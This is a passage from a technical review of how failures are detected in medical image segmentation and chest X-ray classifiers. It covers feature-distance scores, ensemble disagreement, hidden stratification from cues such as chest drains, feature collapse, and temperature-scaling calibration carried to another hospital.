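González and colleagues take the features at the end of the encoder. There are too many to estimate a covariance matrix directly, so they average neighbouring values in blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 until fewer than 10,000 remain. In a timing test, estimating the matrix took about a minute for 10,000 values and almost two hours for 20,000. They then compute each new patch's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all the training patches. Finally, they average these distances over the patches, with more weight on each patch's central voxels, to get one distance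 for the whole scan.

The method rescales this distance so that 0 is the smallest training distance and 1 is twice the largest. If the training distances ran from 10 to 40, a new scan at 40 would score 0.43 and one at 80 would score 1. The method flags a scan if its score exceeds those of 95% of the training scans. It doesn't require retraining the network or collecting examples of failures.

To check whether the score also tracks quality, they sorted the test scans into ten bins by score and calculated

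ESCE = Σ (n_m / n) · |Dice_m − (1 − u_m)|,

where bin m holds n_m of the n scans, with an average Dice of Dice_m and an average score of u_m. ESCE stands for expected segmentation calibration error. It is zero if, for example, scans with a score of 0.3 have an average Dice of 0.7. Nothing in the rescaling makes this true, so it is a demanding test. When they included scans from other sites, the error was 0.15 for distance and 0.39 for softmax confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's outputs by a constant before the softmax, had an error of only 0.02. But it gave most scans nearly the same score, so it could not separate good outlines from bad ones.

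### Other hospitals, distorted scans and wrong organs

The unfamiliar scans included 70 from two public collections with different scanners, slice spacing and patients. González and colleagues also distorted their own 39 test scans, collected 100 scans from patients with Covid-19 or other lung diseases at their own institution, and tested the lung network on scans taken to examine the spleen or colon. For two further tests, they trained networks on MRI scans of the hippocampus (a part of the brain) and the prostate.

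In the table, "missed" is the share of unfamiliar scans that a method did not flag. The best rival is the other method with the highest AUROC for telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones. Test-time augmentation flips the scan in several directions and measures how much the outputs vary. The energy score combines the network's raw outputs.

| Unfamiliar scans | Distance: AUROC | Distance: missed | Best rival: AUROC | Best rival: missed |
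|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two other collections | 96% | 4% | 75% (Monte Carlo dropout) | 79% |
| Noise, blur and other artefacts | 83% | 45% | 63% (test-time augmentation) | 87% |
| Scaling, rotation and shifting | 89% | 24% | 76% (energy score) | 53% |
| Own institution, Covid-19 | 93% | 14% | 89% (test-time augmentation) | 32% |
| Own institution, other diseases | 92% | 18% | 95% (test-time augmentation) | 28% |
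| Spleen scans | 96% | 7% | 95% (test-time augmentation) | 29% |
| Colon scans | 98% | 0% | 95% (test-time augmentation) | 37% |
| Hippocampus MRI from other sites | 100% | 0% | 100% (softmax confidence) | 0% |
| Prostate MRI from other sites | 100% | 0% | 100% (Monte Carlo dropout) | 0% |

Distance had its clearest advantage on the other two collections. The MRI tests were easy, probably because MRI brightness varies a lot between hospitals. The comparison did not include ensembles.

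### Bad outlines among familiar scans

González and colleagues call a failure silent if the outline has a Dice below 0.6 and the method does not flag it. The distance method left no silent failures among the scans from the two other collections. But it flagged 96% of those scans, and a method that flags nearly every scan from another hospital will catch nearly every failure there. On one flagged scan, the outline had a Dice of 0.69 and the network had found every lesion. The distance method also failed to flag bad outlines on familiar scans when the lesions were very small or unlike those in the training data.

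At the researchers' own institution, the network's outlines were much worse for other lung diseases than for Covid-19, yet the distances were similar. González and colleagues suggest that the variety of diseases, the long collection period and the use of three scanners may have contributed. We would also expect similar distances if the score mostly detected that a scan came from a different institution. Distance tracked quality better on the artificially distorted scans. It tended to rise as distortion increased and the Dice fell, although the method did not flag some mildly distorted scans with bad outlines.

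Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested the same distance method on data from several organs, including similar Covid-19 and prostate scans. It came first on most datasets at recognising unfamiliar scans, but it was not among the best at detecting failures. Pairwise Dice was the best at detecting failures. In this method, five networks outline the same scan, and the score is the average Dice over the ten possible pairs. Low agreement suggests a failure. Pairwise Dice can miss errors that all the networks share, as when they all wrongly marked the same mass outside the kidneys.

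### What a brightness histogram can do

The Covid-19 study had no simple baseline that ignores the network. *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that uses only brightness. They made a histogram of the voxel brightnesses in each scan, compressed it, and measured its distance to that of the most similar training scan.

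Six of the 13 tests used CT scans and a network that outlines lung nodules. The other seven used MRI scans and a network that outlines a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar scans, the histogram method missed an average of 25% of unfamiliar ones. The best existing method, which measures distance between network features, missed 31%. An ensemble missed about 75%, slightly more than a rule that flagged scans when the predicted structure was unusually large or small.

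The histogram method detected every MRI scan from a different set of scanners, but the network's average Dice was only slightly lower on these scans, at 0.89 instead of 0.92. The corresponding change in CT scanners lowered Dice much more, from 0.50 to 0.18, although other differences between the collections may have contributed. The histogram method missed 88% of these CT scans, and even the best method missed 73%.

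It also detected all the brain scans of healthy people. The correct output for these scans is no tumour, and an average Dice of 0.85 suggests the network produced it for about 85% of them. Vasiliuk and colleagues point out that rejecting these correct outputs should count as an error.

### The failures of a liver network

Bennett and colleagues started from actual failures of an nnU-Net from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The model was trained on 2,840 liver CT scans and had an average Dice of 0.97 in an earlier test. They collected scans of 900 patients from routine care, using 400 for setting thresholds, 400 for an internal test and 100 for an external test. The scans came from 73 sites in eight countries, and 69 of those sites were represented in the external test.

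Routine scans have no expert outlines to compare with, so three readers graded the network's outlines from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 meant edits on fewer than 10% of the liver slices, and grades of 1 to 3 meant major editing. An outline failed if most readers gave it 3 or less. The internal test had 13 failures and the external test had five. The most common failure was a missed part of an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved cysts, tumours that had spread, or a distended stomach.

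For the threshold scans, a single radiologist marked 52 of 400 outlines (13%) as failed. Judging alone, the same radiologist would have marked 10% of the internal test scans and 12% of the external ones as failed. The majority vote therefore explains more of the lower failure rates in the tests, 3% and 5%, than better outlines do.

Three of the six methods used only the network's outputs. The other three used disagreement among the five networks that nnU-Net had trained, whose predictions were already available. One of these three, pairwise surface Dice, was new. It measures how much of the outlines' surfaces agree to within 2 mm. It compares surfaces because two outlines of a large organ can have a high Dice even if their boundaries differ.

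| Method | Internal: failures caught | Internal: false alarms | Internal: AUROC | External: failures caught | External: false alarms | External: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 7 of 13 | 20% | 64% | 2 of 5 | 48% | 60% |
| Energy score | 4 of 13 | 15% | 55% | 0 of 5 | 40% | 37% |
| Temperature scaling | 2 of 13 | 4% | 56% | 1 of 5 | 17% | 47% |
| Ensemble spread per voxel | 10 of 13 | 37% | 78% | 5 of 5 | 46% | 97% |
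| Pairwise Dice | 11 of 13 | 23% | 91% | 5 of 5 | 24% | 100% |
| Pairwise surface Dice | 13 of 13 | 12% | 97% | 5 of 5 | 23% | 100% |

Pairwise surface Dice caught all 18 failures, but the Wilson interval for 13 out of 13 still runs from 77% to 100%. The paper's own interval is 100% to 100% because it comes from resampling the scans, which cannot produce a miss if there were none. Pairwise surface Dice caught only two more failures than ordinary pairwise Dice, which could be chance. Its lower false alarm rate in the internal test is stronger evidence. That rate is the share of acceptable outlines that a method flagged, and the test included 387 of them.

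### Where feature distance would have ranked

An earlier study from the same group tested feature distance, which Bennett and colleagues did not. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) examined what was apparently the same liver CT network, since the numbers of training and test scans and the average Dice all match. They counted any outline with a Dice below 0.95 as a failure, which gave 22 failures among 248 scans.

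Mahalanobis distance on the full features detected these failures with an AUROC of 41%, which rose to 59% after average pooling, the kind of reduction used in the Covid-19 study. The best of the other reductions raised it to 68%, and the best nearest-neighbour distance reached 65%. Softmax confidence reached 72%, higher than any of the distance methods. The distance figures are somewhat inflated because Woodland and colleagues chose the best settings using results on the test scans. Softmax confidence did poorly in the 2026 evaluation, so distance would probably have ranked low there too, though the two studies define failure differently.

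Distance did much better on liver MRI scans from another hospital, where the best nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 87%, compared with 57% for softmax confidence. Only seven of those 352 scans counted as failures. On 27 MRI scans from MD Anderson itself, softmax confidence did slightly better, at 96% compared with 94%.

### Measuring distance at the outline

Feature distance usually describes the whole scan, whereas pairwise Dice depends on the outline. Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, tested whether this difference explains the gap. They took features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image network, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of new prostate scans from scans with expert outlines. They then used only the features that overlapped the predicted outline on each scan.

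Their measure is the AURC, with 1 − Dice as the error, minus the AURC of a perfect ranking. Lower is better. Multiplied by 100, it was 7.3 for whole-scan features and 3.0 for features at the outline. A Mahalanobis distance based only on the outline's shape, such as how round it was, scored 2.8, and pairwise Dice scored 3.7. With only 86 scans from five sites, the order of the last three methods is uncertain. Distance can therefore help find failures if it measures how unusual the outline is. Joham and colleagues caution that shape may help less with lesions, which have no standard form. Covid-19 lung damage is one example.

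They calculated these figures separately for each site and then averaged them, because pooling the sites can make a method look better than it is. Suppose hospital A has five failures among 50 scans and hospital B has 40 among 50. A score that gives every scan from B the same high value and every scan from A the same low value has a pooled AUROC of about 85%. Within each hospital its AUROC is 50%, so it cannot help a doctor at B decide which outlines to correct. In the prostate data, the average Dice ranged from 0.18 at one site to 0.89 at another, so pooling could have distorted the results substantially.

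### Thresholds need local failures

The Covid-19 study sets its threshold using only training scans, so that the method flags 5% of them. This does not control how many failures the method catches, and the 5% may not hold for new scans. The published error rates imply that the method flagged about 14% of the familiar test scans. With another network design, HighResNet, and the features that the researchers preferred, it flagged about three-quarters of them.

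Bennett and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised the share of failures caught minus the share of false alarms. This method requires examples of both failures and successes from the hospitals that will use the network. In the external test, the threshold for pairwise surface Dice caused false alarms on 23% of acceptable outlines, about twice the internal rate. The AUROC was so close to 100% that another threshold could have caught the same five failures with very few false alarms, but finding it would have required labelled failures from the external sites.

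Such failures are rare when the network works well. At the internal test's failure rate, readers would have to grade about 1,500 scans to find 50 failures. If an update halved the failure rate, they would need about 3,000. Bennett and colleagues warn that hospitals may have to repeat this work after each update, because the old threshold may no longer suit the new model. Hospitals can't simply reuse the earlier failures, since the updated network may outline those scans correctly and fail on others.

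### From an alarm to an accuracy figure

Distance is most useful for flagging bad outlines when a hospital has no labelled failures yet and most unfamiliar scans would get bad outlines. It can catch a scan of the wrong organ, for example. It is less useful if a hospital buys a new scanner and the network still outlines its scans well, because distance then flags many good outlines for doctors to review. It also misses failures on scans that look familiar.

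An alarm only has to go off more often for bad outlines than for good ones, but an accuracy figure has to match the share of outlines that are good. How many of the flagged scans are failures depends heavily on how often the network fails. In the internal liver test, pairwise surface Dice flagged about 59 scans, of which 13 (22%) were failures. If 13% of all outlines had failed, the same detection and false alarm rates would have made about 55% of the flagged scans failures.

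The method failed on none of the roughly 341 internal scans that it did not flag. By the same arithmetic as for error-free regions of a map, this gives 95% confidence that accuracy on such scans is at least 99%. For the roughly 73 unflagged external scans, the lower bound is only 96%. These figures are based on the readers' grades. They are averages over all the unflagged scans in each test, so they do not give the accuracy for any particular kind of liver.

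## Chest X-ray errors hidden among familiar images

A classifier can do badly on patients whose X-rays look like thousands of others in its training data. The best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found that a classifier recognised pneumothorax much better in patients who already had a drain. Patients without a drain are in more danger and have more to gain from the diagnosis.

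In hidden stratification, a labelled class contains subsets without labels of their own, and the model may do much worse on some of them. The larger subsets dominate the average, so a good overall result can hide poor performance on the smaller ones.

### A classifier that partly learned the drain

The classifier was trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked the test X-rays with pneumothorax for drains and found that 80% showed one. The AUROC was 94% for pneumothorax with a drain and 77% without, compared with 87% overall. When the classifier reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

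The overall AUROC of 87% doesn't quite fit the other figures. If we compare both groups with the same X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC must be the average of the two groups' AUROCs, weighted by group size. With drains in 80% of cases, that average is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 77% = 90.6%. An overall 87% would fit a drain share of about 59%. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports an even lower share for the same collection, with drains in 50% of men and 43% of women with pneumothorax. The size of the untreated group is therefore uncertain, but the 17-point gap between the groups doesn't depend on it.

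The labels add some uncertainty too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) states that they came from radiologists' written reports and that some images taken after treatment are still labeled positive. On those images, the drain may be the only sign of the condition.

If the classifier's features mostly reflect whether a drain is present, an X-ray of an untreated pneumothorax, which has no drain, will land in a dense region among the many X-rays that show neither. The X-ray described earlier fits this prediction, because it showed a pneumothorax and its five nearest neighbours did not, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not measure density.

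Even a perfectly correct map of local accuracy would not reveal the problem. Suppose a region holds 1,000 X-rays without drains, 20 of them with an untreated pneumothorax, and the classifier outputs "no pneumothorax" for all of them. Its accuracy there is 98%, but its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, is zero. The map therefore has to show sensitivity as well as accuracy, and sensitivity can be estimated only from patients with the disease.

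Hidden subsets can be common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also trained a network on 13,942 cases to tell normal from abnormal bone X-rays. Degenerative joint disease was the most common of the three types of abnormality they examined, with a prevalence of 43%, yet the network's AUROC for it was only 76%. Metal hardware, such as screws and plates, had a prevalence of 11% and an AUROC of 98%. Hardware is easy to see, but joint disease is often subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of it as abnormal. More training images with the same faulty labels would have raised the density without correcting this problem.

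Rarity mattered more in their hip X-rays. A network that detected 98.1% of all hip fractures detected only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. But it detected 95.7% of an even rarer type, so prevalence alone did not determine its performance.

### Searching for groups with many errors

Reading errors by hand takes radiologists a lot of time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried k-means clustering, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around their centres. They clustered the test X-rays with pneumothorax by the classifier's features, then compared the clusters' error rates. Only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on the bone X-rays, where the two clusters had similar shares of images with hardware (29% and 26%).

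Olesen and colleagues refined the idea and found a second cue of this kind. They ranked clusters by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for those without. Lower scores are better. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, they looked at 100 X-rays from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables from a heart monitor appeared in 95% of the X-rays in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the cables as a sign of disease.

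In their experiments, the pneumothorax classifier's AUROC also differed significantly between men and women on a test set with the usual mix of drains, but not when both sexes had the same share of drains. A map divided by sex would have shown a real difference in accuracy but made sex look like the cause instead of drains.

Both studies clustered patients with the disease separately from those without it. This helps a developer find a fault in the model, but a doctor can't use the clusters for a new patient without already knowing the diagnosis.

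### Fifteen groups of heart X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) grouped chest X-rays without using the diagnoses. They trained a network on 178,684 X-rays to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They clustered X-rays using features from CLIP, a separate vision-language model trained to match everyday pictures with captions. CLIP's features might capture a pacemaker or a camera angle that the classifier's features don't.

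The clustering gives an image a probability of belonging to group j that is proportional to

P(group j) · P(z | group j) · P(ŷ | group j)^γ,

where z is the image's compressed CLIP feature vector, ŷ is the classifier's prediction and γ sets how much the prediction counts. Bissoto and colleagues fitted 15 groups to one set of held-out X-rays and then assigned 22,281 others to them. The resulting groups contained between 223 and 4,354 images.

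| Measure | Range over the 15 groups |
|---|---|
| Share of patients with cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% |
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 67% to 89% |

Groups based on recorded information, such as age, sex, race and camera position, differed less. Their accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% and their sensitivity from 39% to 60%.

Clustering always returns groups, so Bissoto and colleagues checked theirs in several ways. They used separate images to form and test the groups, so that a group would not look bad merely because the images used to form it happened to include many errors. They compared each group with all the other images and made the significance tests stricter to allow for the number of comparisons. Accuracy still differed significantly in 11 of the 15 groups, and sensitivity in seven. They also looked for recorded characteristics that were unusually common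 in each group. Some groups consisted mostly of side views, and one of the worst included many images showing pacemakers.

In another check, the researchers added two artefacts, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, mostly to X-rays showing cardiomegaly. They then trained a new classifier, which learned to rely on the artefacts. The clustering separated all four combinations of the artefacts without being given their locations or labels. Dividing the images by only one artefact missed much of the difference in accuracy. This shows the method can find strong visual cues, though real ones may be fainter.

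Disease prevalence explains most of the spread in accuracy. If π is the share of patients with the disease,

accuracy = π · sensitivity + (1 − π) · specificity,

where specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly clears. Over the whole test set, sensitivity was 47% and specificity 94%. With those values in every group, accuracy would be 90% at a prevalence of 8% and 65% at a prevalence of 61%. The observed range is only slightly wider.

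Bissoto and colleagues therefore rely on sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which do not depend on prevalence. The way the groups were formed still affects these metrics, because the clustering used the classifier's predictions. In a group containing only images that the classifier classifies as enlarged, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0% by definition. The worst group is close to this, with a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 2% and an accuracy of 61%.

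This was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from the rest. Grouping by prediction can lower AUROC too. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model's predicted probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its AUROC is 83% over all patients but only 72% among those with probabilities above 0.5, because their scores are more alike. The same effect could explain some of the group's low AUROC of 67%.

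The group is still useful to a doctor, who learns that about four in ten of its positive results are false alarms. A developer could check whether the groups add anything to the classifier's confidence by forming groups from the predicted probabilities alone and seeing how much the CLIP features improve them.

### Grouping X-rays by spatial frequency

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026), from the company AZmed, groups X-rays by spatial frequency and uses no neural features. Gradual changes in brightness across the chest are low frequencies, while sharp edges and grain are high ones. Halimi and colleagues argue that training makes a network insensitive to details of how an image was made, so its features may omit the irregularities that cause errors.

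A Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency is present in an image. Averaging the strengths over all directions gives a profile

P(r) = average of |F(u, v)| over all (u, v) at distance r from zero frequency,

where F is the transform. The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation between their profiles. Doubling every value in a profile leaves this distance unchanged, so the method compares the balance between coarse and fine detail, not overall strength.

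The researchers trained classifiers for three lung conditions on X-rays from one hospital and tested them on collections from that hospital and three other sources. They divided the pooled test images into between two and ten clusters and measured how much the AUROC varied across clusters. The variation was sometimes nearly twice as large as for random groups with the same sizes and the same numbers of sick patients. Group size and prevalence therefore can't explain the extra variation, but differences between hospitals might, because the random groups did not preserve each cluster's mix of hospitals. For atelectasis, the AUROC was 89% on the Spanish collection and 74% on one of the American ones, so clusters that only sorted images by source would also have differed in AUROC.

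Halimi and colleagues then clustered each collection separately, which avoids this problem. They put images from clusters with fewer than ten members into one group of outliers. In seven of nine tests on images from other hospitals, the classifiers did worse on the outliers than on the whole test set, by up to 21 points of AUROC. In the other two, they did about four points better. A method based on distance in feature space isolated errors less well, since the AUROC on its outliers was higher than average in four of the nine tests.

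The most striking case was a group of X-rays with an AUROC of 64.5% for fluid around the lung, when no division by age, sex or camera position had produced a group below 82%. The 64.5% figure matches the AUROC of the outlier group for the same collection, and that group may well be small. With 20 sick and 20 healthy patients, an AUROC of 80% would have a standard error of about seven points.

On images from the training hospital, the classifier did not do noticeably worse on the outliers. Halimi and colleagues suggest that it had learned to handle the whole range of frequency profiles there. If so, scarcity of similar training images does matter, but developers have to compare images by their frequencies to detect it. The training hospital contributed only 256 test images per condition, though, too few to rule out a moderate difference between outliers and other images.

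### Small lesions in whole-image features

Features can also omit the disease itself. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied five foundation models, large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. These models cut an X-ray into small square patches, compute a feature vector for each patch and combine these into a single vector, or embedding, for the whole image. Developers often build classifiers and maps on this embedding.

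Muthyala and colleagues took X-rays from three large collections and made a small change to half of them, such as blurring an 8-by-8-pixel square in a 1,024-by-1,024 image. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's embeddings to tell altered images from unaltered ones. For the blurred squares, its AUROC was between 50.0% and 50.3% with every model and collection, about the same as guessing. A conventional network trained on the small area around the blur detected it with an AUROC of 98% in one collection, so the blur was detectable from the pixels.

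They attribute this to dilution. An image of this size contains 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so one patch contributes about 1/4,096 of an average over all of them. Larger changes were easier to detect. With a blurred square of 64 by 64 pixels, or 0.39% of the image, the two largest models reached AUROCs of about 69% to 79%, while two smaller models stayed below 57%. There is therefore no fixed size, such as 1% of the image, below which every embedding fails.

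When the researchers used only the features of the patches that contained the change, the AUROC was at least 99% in every case where the whole-image embedding had performed close to chance. This is surprisingly high, given that the conventional network, trained on the pixels at the right spot, reached only 69% for the smallest blur, of 4 by 4 pixels. The paper defines the local average only for altered images. If the unaltered images' features were averaged over a different area, the linear classifier could have detected that difference instead of the blur.

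The comparison is clearer in the test on real lesions. Radiologists had drawn boxes around nodules, masses and calcifications, and Muthyala and colleagues compared these boxes with random regions of equal size from X-rays without that type of lesion. The AUROC was 90% to 99% with local features and 56% to 86% with whole-image embeddings. Some random regions may have fallen outside the lungs, which would make the local task easier. The local method also requires the lesion's location, which is usually what the doctor wants to find out.

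Whole-image embeddings did worse on small lesions than on large ones in 14 of 15 comparisons. For nodules, the embedding from a model trained on chest X-rays had an AUROC of 61% for the smaller half and 85% for the larger half. Some of these comparisons are very imprecise. Only 31 test images had masses, about 15 in each half, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 33 points or more.

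### When two images share a location

If two X-rays that differ only in a small nodule have the same features, the classifier will be wrong about one of them. Any map of accuracy over that feature space will also give both X-rays the same estimate, no matter how many labelled cases it uses.

An image can get nearly the same reliability estimate with and without a nodule, even if its features differ. This happens when the nodule shifts the image in feature space by much less than the width of the map's neighbourhoods, because nearly the same cases then determine both estimates. If a linear classifier does no better than guessing at telling the two versions apart, their embeddings may still differ in a way that a more flexible classifier could detect.

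*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes a closely related failure called feature collapse, in which a feature extractor maps familiar and unfamiliar data to the same location. It credits the term to a 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues. A method that assigns high confidence to images close to the training data will then do the same for the unfamiliar ones. The dogs that landed among the cats in an earlier experiment are an example. In the nodule case, both X-rays may come from the same hospital and count as familiar, but the loss of information has the same effect on a map.

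Collapse follows from how classifiers learn. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier can discard much of its input when a few cues, even accidental ones, are enough to do well on the training data. If a network can detect pneumothorax from the drain, training does little to make it retain the faint edge of the collapsed lung.

### What better features would cost

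One remedy is to train the feature extractor f so that different images stay apart. A bi-Lipschitz constraint requires

L₁ · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x − x′‖

for any two images x and x′, where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The left side prevents two different images from having the same features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that such constraints reduced collapse, whereas training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent it. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), a constrained network gave familiar and unfamiliar images densities that did not overlap at all, which rules out collapse between those two sets.

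The guarantee is weak for small lesions because it depends on the distance between images. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a 45-by-45-pixel nodule that changes each of its pixels by 0.1 moves the image a distance of 4.5. Brightening the whole X-ray by 0.01, which no doctor would care about, moves it by 10.2. The constraint keeps the nodule from disappearing completely, but the nodule can still matter less than a trivial change in exposure.

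Local features are more promising, but someone has to supply the locations. In the collection with boxes, three radiologists drew 1,462 boxes on 3,543 X-rays for the three types of lesion. A hospital could instead train a detector to propose locations, but it would have to measure how often the detector misses a lesion.

A developer who changes the features can still use the old diagnoses, by running the held-out X-rays through the new network and checking its predictions against the same labels. But if the developer tries many feature spaces and keeps the one with the best map, the final test needs fresh cases. Features that preserve more detail may also spread the images over more dimensions. By the nearest-neighbour rate given earlier, each extra dimension doubles the factor by which the number of cases must grow to halve the error.

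Even with perfect features, the hospital would have too few patients with the disease. Suppose 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax and a fifth of those patients have no drain, so one X-ray in 100 shows an untreated case. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten points requires roughly 35 such cases, or 3,500 randomly chosen X-rays. Estimating it to within five points requires about 14,000 X-rays. Searching the written reports for likely cases would reduce the work, but might miss subtle cases that the radiologists missed.

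### What several maps would cost

Another remedy is to keep several maps, such as one based on CLIP, one on a medical model and one on spatial frequency, because each might show something the others don't. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on biomedical images and text, the spread of performance was similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung diseases, while none of the CLIP groups had been.

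The same labelled cases can be used for all the maps, so reading the maps separately requires few additional cases. Suppose each map has 15 groups and a hospital wants evidence of at least 95% accuracy in each group, with a 5% total chance of false approval across all groups. With one map, each group needs 112 error-free cases. With three maps, there are 45 groups and each group needs 133. A patient may then have three different accuracy figures, and a cautious doctor would use the lowest.

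Combining the maps takes many more cases, because three maps with 15 groups each have 3,375 possible combinations. Maps based on known characteristics have the same problem. Dividing patients by drain, sex, camera position and four age bands gives 32 combinations. Each combination needs at least 59 cases, all error-free, so this takes 1,888 cases even if patients are evenly spread. Examining the four characteristics one at a time takes only 236, since every patient counts towards all four.

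Li, Li and colleagues (2026) choose the less demanding option for this reason in *Beyond Metadata*. Their method, CAPRA, estimates characteristics such as age band and image quality from the image itself, and corrects the estimates using a small set of images with recorded characteristics. It examines the model's errors along each characteristic separately. CAPRA can therefore audit images without recorded characteristics, but averaging can still hide a failure confined to one combination, such as older women without a drain. The developer also has to choose the characteristics in advance, and nobody would have listed chest drains before a radiologist noticed them among the errors.

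## Calibration carried from one hospital to another

A hospital that buys an image classifier may have few labelled cases of its own, so it relies on confidences and accuracy figures that the developer measured elsewhere. In the Boston University preprint *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested how well such figures hold at another hospital. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The networks ranked patients less accurately on the Boston data, and a standard correction fitted on the Stanford data made their wrong predictions more confident.

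### Two networks in a second hospital

The networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, learned to recognise pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) from 191,027 frontal X-rays. The Stanford test used 202 others, and the Boston test used 1,816 X-rays for pneumothorax and 1,702 for effusion.

DenseNet's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 93.5% at Stanford to 81.0% in Boston, while ResNet's fell from 91.4% to 83.6%. A developer who picked the better network at Stanford would have picked the worse one for Boston. The fall in DenseNet's AUROC is better supported than the change in ranking. The two networks' 95% intervals overlap at both hospitals, and at the 3.5% prevalence that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, only about seven of its 202 X-rays show a pneumothorax. DenseNet again did better on the 147 Boston X-rays with no other abnormality, but only 20 of those showed a pneumothorax.

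Differences in labelling may account for part of the fall. Radiologists labelled the 202 Stanford X-rays, whereas software extracted the Boston labels from written reports. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) compared a DenseNet-121's performance against automatic labels at an American hospital and against the consensus of five radiologists in Vietnam. Its average AUROC rose from 82.9% to 89.3%, which they consider consistent with cleaner labels. Zhang and colleagues also used the 202 images to choose which version of each network to keep, so the Stanford figures are probably a little too high.

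To explain the change in ranking, Zhang and colleagues looked at heatmaps of the image areas that contributed most to confident predictions. The heatmap centred on the upper right lung in 15 of DenseNet's 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax and in all eight of its confident false alarms. They suggest that DenseNet had learned where pneumothorax usually appears at Stanford, much as the earlier classifier had partly learned to recognise chest drains. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few dozen heatmaps that people judged by eye.

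### Expected calibration error and temperature scaling

The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), has the same form as the ESCE in the Covid-19 segmentation study, but with predictions binned by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where bin m holds n_m of the n predictions, acc_m is the share of them that are correct and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

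Temperature scaling is the simplest way to reduce it. For a network with one output z per disease, the adjusted probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)),

and the developer chooses the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled held-out cases. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 100%. With an output of 1.39, the probability is 80% at T = 1 and 86% at T = 0.75. With an output of −1.39, it falls from 20% to 14%. A probability of 50% stays where it is, so no diagnosis changes, and the patients keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same too.

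### Applying the Stanford temperature in Boston

Zhang and colleagues fitted one temperature for each network and disease on the 202 Stanford images, then applied it to the Boston data. All four temperatures were below 1, so both networks appeared underconfident at Stanford. The table gives the Boston results before and after scaling.

| Network and disease | Temperature | ECE in points | Confidence on wrong predictions |
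|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 2.2 → 2.8 | 83.3% → 86.4% |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.746 | 18.1 → 18.1 | 72.1% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 4.9 → 4.6 | 79.1% → 81.9% |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.764 | 10.0 → 10.5 | 70.2% → 74.1% |

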